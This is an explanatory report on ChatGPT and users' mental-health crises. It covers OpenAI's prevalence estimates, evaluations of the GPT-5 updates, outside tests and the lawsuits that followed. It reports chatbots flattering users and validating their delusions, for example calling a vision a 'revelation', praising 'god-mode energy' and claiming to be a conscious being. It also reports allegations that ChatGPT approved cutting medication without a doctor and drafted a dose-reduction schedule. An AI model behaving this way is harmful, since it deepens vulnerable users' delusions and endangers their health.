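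The method is important because rare conditions are hard to count. OpenAI explains that to catch a useful share of real cases, it has to accept some false alarms. The following illustration uses invented error rates. Suppose that 0.07% of a million users, or 700 people, really are in a psychotic or manic crisis. A detector that catches 90% of them finds 630. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, it adds about 999 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct is then

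630 ÷ (630 + 999) ≈ 39%.

So most of the people the detector flags are not in crisis, even though it clears 99.9% of those who aren't. It flags 1,629 people, more than twice the number actually in crisis. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would lower the count to about 1,130, even if the users' health stayed the same. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect its numbers and that its estimates "may change materially".

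OpenAI has not said whether its 0.07% figure is a raw count of flags or has been corrected for false alarms. If it is a raw count, OpenAI's detector must wrongly flag no more than about 0.07% of users, since otherwise the false alarms alone would exceed the total. The figure also misses people who keep their delusions out of the chat.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the crises

OpenAI looked for signs of a crisis among users, whatever had started it. The 0.07% could include someone with long-standing psychosis who mentions it in passing, as well as someone whose delusion began in a conversation with ChatGPT. Landymore called the figures perhaps the clearest insight yet into crises that unfold after a sycophantic chatbot validates a user's delusions, but OpenAI did not count those crises separately.

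Many of ChatGPT's 800 million users would be unwell even if it had no effect on anyone. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* cites figures from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity, showing that nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness each year and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. These rates are far higher than OpenAI's, but they cover a whole year in one country, while OpenAI searched one week of messages from around the world. A reader in the forum thread compared the 0.07% with the 2.8% of American adults who have bipolar disorder in a given year, and concluded that OpenAI's figure was not notably high. This is weak evidence, because most people with bipolar disorder are not manic in any particular week. A fair benchmark would be the weekly rate of acute episodes among people of similar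 ages in the same countries.

A trend would help more, and OpenAI could measure one by running the same detector on conversations from before, during and after the sycophantic update of April 2025. It would have to allow for changes in who uses ChatGPT, though. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites an earlier OpenAI statement that by May 2025 adoption was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest.

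Heavy use can be a symptom of a mental-health crisis as well as a cause, so comparing heavy users with light ones can't separate the two. Randomly assigning users to different models would avoid this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes A/B tests that give different groups of users different models, but it reports only on the models' replies. If OpenAI also compared how many people in each group later showed signs of psychosis, it could learn whether one model was worse for users than another.

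A review of health records at a large medical centre linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients (Dolan, 2026, *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*). In 61% of these cases, the patient was having a first episode of psychosis. That fits Dupré's accounts of people with no known history, but the review shows only an association, and some cases may not be recorded. The Observer reports that doctors let a British sign-maker keep using his devices after he was detained in a psychiatric facility. It took months for anyone to connect his psychosis with the hours he had spent talking to Grok.

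The number of people at risk may also be much larger than the number in crisis. Altman wrote that "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states" could have serious problems, but mental health professionals told The New York Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They said the people most vulnerable to constant validation included those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Most of these people would not be among the 0.07% in any given week.

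### What the GPT-5 update improved

On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to users in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating answers or advising. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT tells him that nothing in the sky can do that, offers calming exercises and suggests talking to a professional or someone he trusts. An example about emotional reliance is less convincing. ChatGPT tells the user that people offer things it can't, then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier or better than talking to people. Platformer objected that the question invites a compliment and more conversation.

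OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways:

| Type of conversation | Fall in unwanted replies in live traffic, against August GPT-5 | Fall in unwanted replies as judged by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Score on hard automated tests, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

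For the middle column, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Random disagreement of this sort would tend to make two models look more alike, so it probably did not create the improvement. However, the clinicians came from OpenAI's own network, and the company does not say whether they knew which model had written each reply. It also does not give the starting rate, so a 39% fall could mean that unwanted replies dropped from 50% to about 30%, or from 5% to 3%.

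The automated scores are the easiest to misread. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that other AI models graded the answers and that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models were not handling well, so the older model was almost certain to score badly. OpenAI says the error rates do not represent average traffic, so scores of 27% for the older model and 92% for the newer one do not mean that they mishandle 73% and 8% of ordinary conversations about delusions.

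The scores also changed when OpenAI published new results for the same two versions of GPT-5 in November. The August version's score for emotional reliance rose from 51% to 69%. In October, OpenAI had reported that the update raised the score for conversations about self-harm intent from 87% to 93%, but in November both versions scored 89%. The November results still showed an improvement on delusions, psychosis and mania, from 25% to 94%.

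In the November results, GPT-5-thinking scored 47% on the mental-health test, better than the August default but only half the October default's score. Routing sensitive conversations from the October default to GPT-5-thinking might therefore have made the replies worse for users with delusions, although GPT-5-thinking beat both defaults on self-harm.

OpenAI also tested whether its safeguards still weakened in long conversations, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult ones. Johannes Heidecke, who leads the company's safety systems, told Wired that there was now "much less of this gradual decline" but still room for improvement.

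### Adler's call for proof

Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021 and left the company in late 2024, published an essay in The New York Times the day after the estimates came out. He was responding to Altman's October 14 post, which gave assurances about mental health and announced erotica for verified adults. Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users* quotes Adler's reply to the assurances, "Prove it." Adler called the new figures a "great first step" but criticised OpenAI for leaving out rates from the previous few months. Without them, nobody outside the company could tell whether things had improved.

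In *Moral hazard*, DT Next's reprint of the essay, Adler asks for regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems. Raicu notes his earlier warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. An estimate that works out at over a million users a week with signs of suicidal planning is unflattering, so OpenAI deserves some credit for releasing it. But the company put the 65% to 80% improvement in its subtitle and withheld the historical data readers would need to judge that claim.

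### Outside tests

Psychologists at King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK reported much less reassuring results after a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist played patients in conversations with the free version of GPT-5. eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025), which relies on a report in The Guardian, says that ChatGPT went along with a self-described "next Einstein" and offered to model crypto investments around his imaginary discovery. When a character described a plan that would endanger himself and his wife, ChatGPT did not challenge it at first and suggested emergency services only after the scenario escalated.

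ChatGPT also congratulated a man on his "god-mode energy" after he said he was invincible. This closely resembles OpenAI's own August example of a driver who felt invincible. A few role-plays can't show how often ChatGPT fails, and eWeek does not say whether the testers used GPT-5 before or after October 3. If they tested it after, the failure is serious, because OpenAI had anticipated this situation.

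The New York Times reported that other researchers, at the MIT Media Lab, found the new model significantly better in conversations mimicking mental health crises. The lab's *The chatbot delusion crisis* describes how a team without access to company data had chatbots play distressed users based on 18 publicly reported cases. Simulated users allow many more trials than human actors, but a chatbot's imitation of psychosis may be tidier than real psychosis.

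The Observer reports that in tests by Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, GPT-4o consistently validated a simulated user's delusions. The later GPT-5.2 was consistently safe and became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing. These tests are the best outside evidence that OpenAI fixed much of what Dupré's sources described, at least for people using the newer model. GPT-4o remained available to paying subscribers until February 2026.

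### OpenAI's later figures

Platformer had hoped for updated estimates within six months or a year. In its February 2026 update, OpenAI said more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week but gave no new percentages for users in crisis. It later told The Observer that the October estimates "come with uncertainty", and in April the newspaper was still citing the figure of 560,000.

OpenAI has published test scores more regularly, and they have not always improved. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, scored 88% on the hard mental-health test, down from 94% for the October model, and 95% on emotional reliance, down from 99%. Early measurements in live traffic suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had low statistical confidence in both.

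By August 2026, OpenAI was testing its models with simulated users who respond to what the model says, and grading every reply instead of only the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in the self-harm simulations broke OpenAI's rules, up from 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such increase in its live tests. It released the model and said it would investigate why the results differed.

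## OpenAI's defence in court and the spread of lawsuits

On November 6, 2025, ten days after OpenAI published its weekly estimates, three ChatGPT users and the families of four others sued the company and Altman in California. Dupré covered the seven suits the next day, after The Wall Street Journal and CNN first reported them. The plaintiffs say that heavy use of ChatGPT drew people into delusions and mental-health crises, and that four of them died as a result.

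| ChatGPT user | Age | Who is suing | Alleged harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | His parents | Death by suicide |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | A parent | Death by suicide |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 | A parent | Death by suicide |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | His wife, Kate Fox | Death by suicide |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Himself | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Herself | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
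| Allan Brooks | 48 | Himself | Delusions |

The ages come from a petition in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026), where the plaintiffs' lawyers give two different ages for Enneking. OpenAI had responded to an earlier article about Irwin with its stock statement.

All seven plaintiffs claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively, failed to warn users and engaged in unfair business practices. The four bereaved families also claim wrongful death and argue that OpenAI broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Shamblin's parents also cite the state's manslaughter law. These are still civil claims, but the families cite criminal laws because breaking one can help to prove negligence.

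According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs also say that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". That accusation is about the May 2024 launch, but the internal warnings that The New York Times uncovered were about the April 2025 update, so they don't prove the accusation.

OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" in a statement to news outlets. It said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, "de-escalate conversations" and guide people towards real-world support. In the passage Dupré quotes, the company neither accepted nor disputed any particular allegation, including the claim that ChatGPT recommended a crisis line only once in its last, four-hour conversation with Shamblin. If that claim is right, it fits OpenAI's admission in August that its safeguards weaken in long exchanges.

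The plaintiffs' lawyers call the group's condition "AI delusional disorder", as in Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases*. Neither that phrase nor "AI psychosis" is a diagnosis. In their petition, the lawyers also apply it to Adam Raine, although his parents' case is about suicide, not delusions. They were asking the court to treat the suits as alike, so they had a reason to describe everyone's illness in the same words.

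### Joe Ceccanti

Kate Fox gave Futurism several interviews, some before her husband, Ceccanti, died in August 2025. He was an activist and shelter worker in rural Oregon who, Fox says, had no history of psychotic illness. He first used ChatGPT for a construction and permaculture project at their home. The conversations moved to philosophy and spirituality, and he became delusional and increasingly erratic. After an acute manic episode, he was put in psychiatric care against his will. Weeks after his release, he had a second breakdown, which Fox also connects to ChatGPT. He was missing for about two days before his death was discovered.

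Dupré's June 28 article describes a couple very similar to Fox and Ceccanti, including the detail about permaculture. She did not name the couple, and in November she did not say that they were Fox and Ceccanti.

Fox began talking to Futurism before her husband's death, so the lawsuit cannot have shaped everything she told the site. That makes her account more useful than one first given to a lawyer for a complaint. The second breakdown is harder to attribute to ChatGPT than the first, because people often relapse soon after a manic episode, whether or not they use a chatbot.

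### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raine complaint on November 25. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), posted the same day, the company promised to handle such cases "with care, transparency, and respect". It also said the parents had quoted selectively from Adam's chats and that its answer included "difficult facts" about his mental health and circumstances. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December update, it acknowledged that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, subject to the court's final decision. That weakens any suggestion that the Raines wanted to hide the rest.

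OpenAI mainly argues that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claim that a "full reading of his chat history" shows this. His parents say the same chats show that it did, and their lawyer describes "months of encouragement from ChatGPT". They do not have to show that ChatGPT was the only cause, because California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

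This also limits how much Adam's earlier illness can help OpenAI's defence. The company says he told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. A jury would need to know that to consider what might have happened without the chatbot. But the parents' complaint is about how ChatGPT responded to a boy who was confiding such thoughts, and someone who already has them may be more easily harmed by a bad reply.

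OpenAI also argues that if ChatGPT did contribute to Adam's suicide, the fault lies in his "misuse" of it. Booth (2025) reports in *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology* that the company cited its terms of use, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, and a limited-liability clause under which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth.

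This is the weakest part of the answer. OpenAI listed "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes, but its own rulebook covered how ChatGPT should handle conversations about self-harm, and a company can foresee a use that it forbids. The clause about truth also has little to do with the parents' main complaint, that ChatGPT drew their son in and kept him from his family.

OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times is much stronger. It undercuts any suggestion that the chatbot never pointed him to help. The Raines partly answer it with their allegations about ChatGPT's other replies. Both sides could be right, because a count of referrals doesn't show what ChatGPT said between them.

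MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes another of OpenAI's arguments, that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. OpenAI presumably wants to show that others missed the danger too. But the argument can also hurt the company, because if Adam was telling ChatGPT that nobody listened, sending him back to the same people was unlikely to be enough.

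### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, could also matter in suits like this. It protects companies from liability over comments, pictures and videos on their platforms, and many internet companies have used it to defeat complaints. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that it does not apply to the Raine case because "OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output". OpenAI's model, not another user, generated the replies Adam received, though a company might argue that a chatbot's text derives from the user's prompts and from what other people have written.

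The plaintiffs may also be able to get around the law by attacking a product's design instead of its content. Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's claim that TikTok's features are addictive. The families suing OpenAI likewise blame features such as memory and sycophancy. But design and content are harder to separate in ChatGPT than in a video feed, because a sycophantic design reaches the user as words.

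### John Jacquez and an existing illness

In January 2026, John Jacquez, a 34-year-old from the San Francisco Bay Area, sued OpenAI over repeated hospitalisations. He told his story in Dupré's *Man Who Had Managed Mental Illness Effectively for Years*. He has schizoaffective disorder, which combines symptoms of psychosis and a mood disorder, and had been hospitalised three times before he encountered ChatGPT, most recently in 2019. He says he was then stable for about five years and used early versions of ChatGPT as a search engine without trouble.

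After OpenAI released GPT-4o, he began to treat the chatbot as a friend. He went to hospital in September 2024, after ChatGPT praised a "mathematical cosmology" that his family doubted. In April 2025 OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory. Within a day, according to transcripts in the suit, the chatbot told him it was a conscious spiritual being that his work had awakened. He stopped sleeping, harmed himself and threatened suicide. His family called the police, and he spent about four weeks in inpatient and intensive outpatient care.

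One exchange in the suit is particularly awkward for OpenAI. On May 17, 2025, Jacquez told ChatGPT that he had seen the Virgin Mary while in hospital and short of sleep. ChatGPT allegedly replied that this was a revelation and not a hallucination. Jacquez had stated the warning signs himself, so ChatGPT did not have to infer them. OpenAI had also withdrawn its most sycophantic update almost three weeks earlier.

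Jacquez says he started to doubt his beliefs in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and responded to him differently. His apparent improvement after the change suggests that the model contributed, but he was also reading about other people's crises by then, and schizoaffective disorder can flare up and subside without any chatbot. His first hospital stay linked to ChatGPT came months before the memory upgrade, so the upgrade cannot explain the whole episode.

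He wanted OpenAI to take GPT-4o off the market, and said he would never have used ChatGPT if the company had warned him of the danger. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Dupré's request for comment. It removed GPT-4o for paying subscribers the following month.

### One judge for the California cases

Jacquez's suit soon joined the others. In California, coordination brings related suits from different counties before a single judge, who manages the evidence and motions but doesn't have to try the cases together. The lawyers for the seven November plaintiffs asked for their suits to be coordinated with the Raine case. They estimated that the eight suits would require testimony from at least 20 OpenAI staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and argued that separate judges might reach conflicting decisions. They relied on a 1992 ruling about some 600 breast-implant suits, in which an appeals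 court favoured coordination even though the implants and manufacturers differed.

Judge Stephen Murphy agreed on February 3, 2026, when the group had grown to twelve suits. OpenAI supported the petition, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another suit, opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court order does not explain their objection, but the Raines had the oldest case and the most to lose from waiting for newer ones. Murphy paused all twelve suits until a trial judge took over and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. He did not set a trial date or rule on any of OpenAI's arguments about Adam's death.

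OpenAI wrote later that month that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file a number of new cases. The proceeding included 19 suits when the court chose the lawyers to lead it, according to the Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the team of four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee in August and warned them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay". Microsoft is a defendant alongside OpenAI, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

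The lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco on October 14 and expect them to join the rest. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said ChatGPT had made his son believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. When KQED published the story on December 1, it was still unclear whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

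The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports on a case outside the coordinated proceeding. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause this wrongful-death suit, which concerns two deaths, because the state cases would not resolve every claim in it. The judge did not decide who was to blame for the deaths.

The same month, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked after his former girlfriend said ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her and helped him to harass her. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), Judge Harold Kahn's order applied until a hearing on May 6. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order had little immediate effect, but it protected someone other than the user.

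### Tumbler Ridge

Many of the later suits also come from people harmed by a ChatGPT user. Dupré (2026) reported on September 4, in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, that teachers and students who had survived a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had filed 30 new suits. In February, an 18-year-old killed eight people there, including her mother and stepbrother, and wounded 27. Michigan Public (2026) reported in April on seven earlier suits that families had filed in federal court in San Francisco.

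Of the 50-odd suits, 37 concern a single attack. The total is a useful measure of OpenAI's legal exposure, but it does not mean that more than 50 users had psychotic breakdowns or died by suicide.

OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". The Wall Street Journal reported that, months before the attack, the company considered telling the police after she had described graphic mass violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's leaders decided against it and deactivated the account, and she opened another. The central question is whether OpenAI should have warned the police. The plaintiffs also claim that ChatGPT was dangerously defective and that OpenAI gave the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement".

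In another case, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be difficult for OpenAI to claim the same lack of knowledge in the Tumbler Ridge case, where its staff had debated calling the police. Whether it has a duty to warn is a harder problem, because a broad duty to report would push OpenAI towards more of the monitoring that had angered users in 2025.

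A woman whose husband died in the Florida State shooting argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

### A death after medication advice

In *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, published on October 28, Dupré (2026) described a suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy and died of a seizure. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they say it was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

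The New York Times found that Wan had called ChatGPT a friend and by 2025 was sending it more than 1,500 messages a week. In an earlier exchange, she asked whether she could cut her antidepressant pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT reportedly said yes and called this a form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tolerate. Medical professionals told the Times they had never heard the term.

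Wan's case resembles those of the people in Dupré's June 2025 articles who stopped psychiatric medication while using a chatbot, but Dupré does not describe Wan as delusional, so it is not a case of AI psychosis. The alleged harm is also easier to trace, because a dosing schedule is a specific instruction that doctors can compare with what she took. OpenAI may still contest the cause, because Wan's medicine had been working less well since about 2021 and she was already having seizures almost daily.

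### The states, and how OpenAI's answers changed

On October 14, two weeks before that report, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Hit With Stack of Lawsuits Over ChatGPT Allegedly Coaching Children*, reports that the states accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it coached users into self-harm, pushed them towards violence and reinforced dangerous delusions. Florida had sued in June. Texas has also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

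Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, find long identical passages in the eight complaints, which the states filed separately but with the same outside lawyers. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim, unrelated to mental health, over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

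The states may avoid the biggest difficulty in the families' cases, which is connecting ChatGPT to a death. A state suing over false marketing can concentrate on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time. OpenAI's admissions about long conversations could help the states show what it knew, but they could also help the company argue that it had been open about the risk.

OpenAI replied that it had "built industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It conceded that no system can be perfect and promised more safeguards. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

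In its stock statement of summer 2025, OpenAI said it was trying to understand how ChatGPT might "unintentionally reinforce or amplify" negative behaviour. By November it had new stock wording about recognising distress, de-escalating conversations and guiding people to real-world support. It used this wording in its reply to the seven suits, in its post on the Raine case and, lightly edited, in its February 2026 update. Its reply to the states is more combative. OpenAI now compares itself with its competitors and, in the passages Dupré quotes, no longer mentions that ChatGPT might make a user worse. Lawyers may have advised leaving this out, since plaintiffs can quote such an admission in court.

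It was also risky for OpenAI to use the phrase "industry-leading" in answer to an accusation that it overstated safety. A week earlier, the Youth AI Safety Institute had published its critical tests of the parental alerts. OpenAI cited parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections to the states as examples of its protections. Of these, only the break reminders would apply to the adults Dupré wrote about in June 2025. OpenAI had better evidence to offer on protecting those adults, since outside researchers had found its newer models much less likely to reinforce a delusion.
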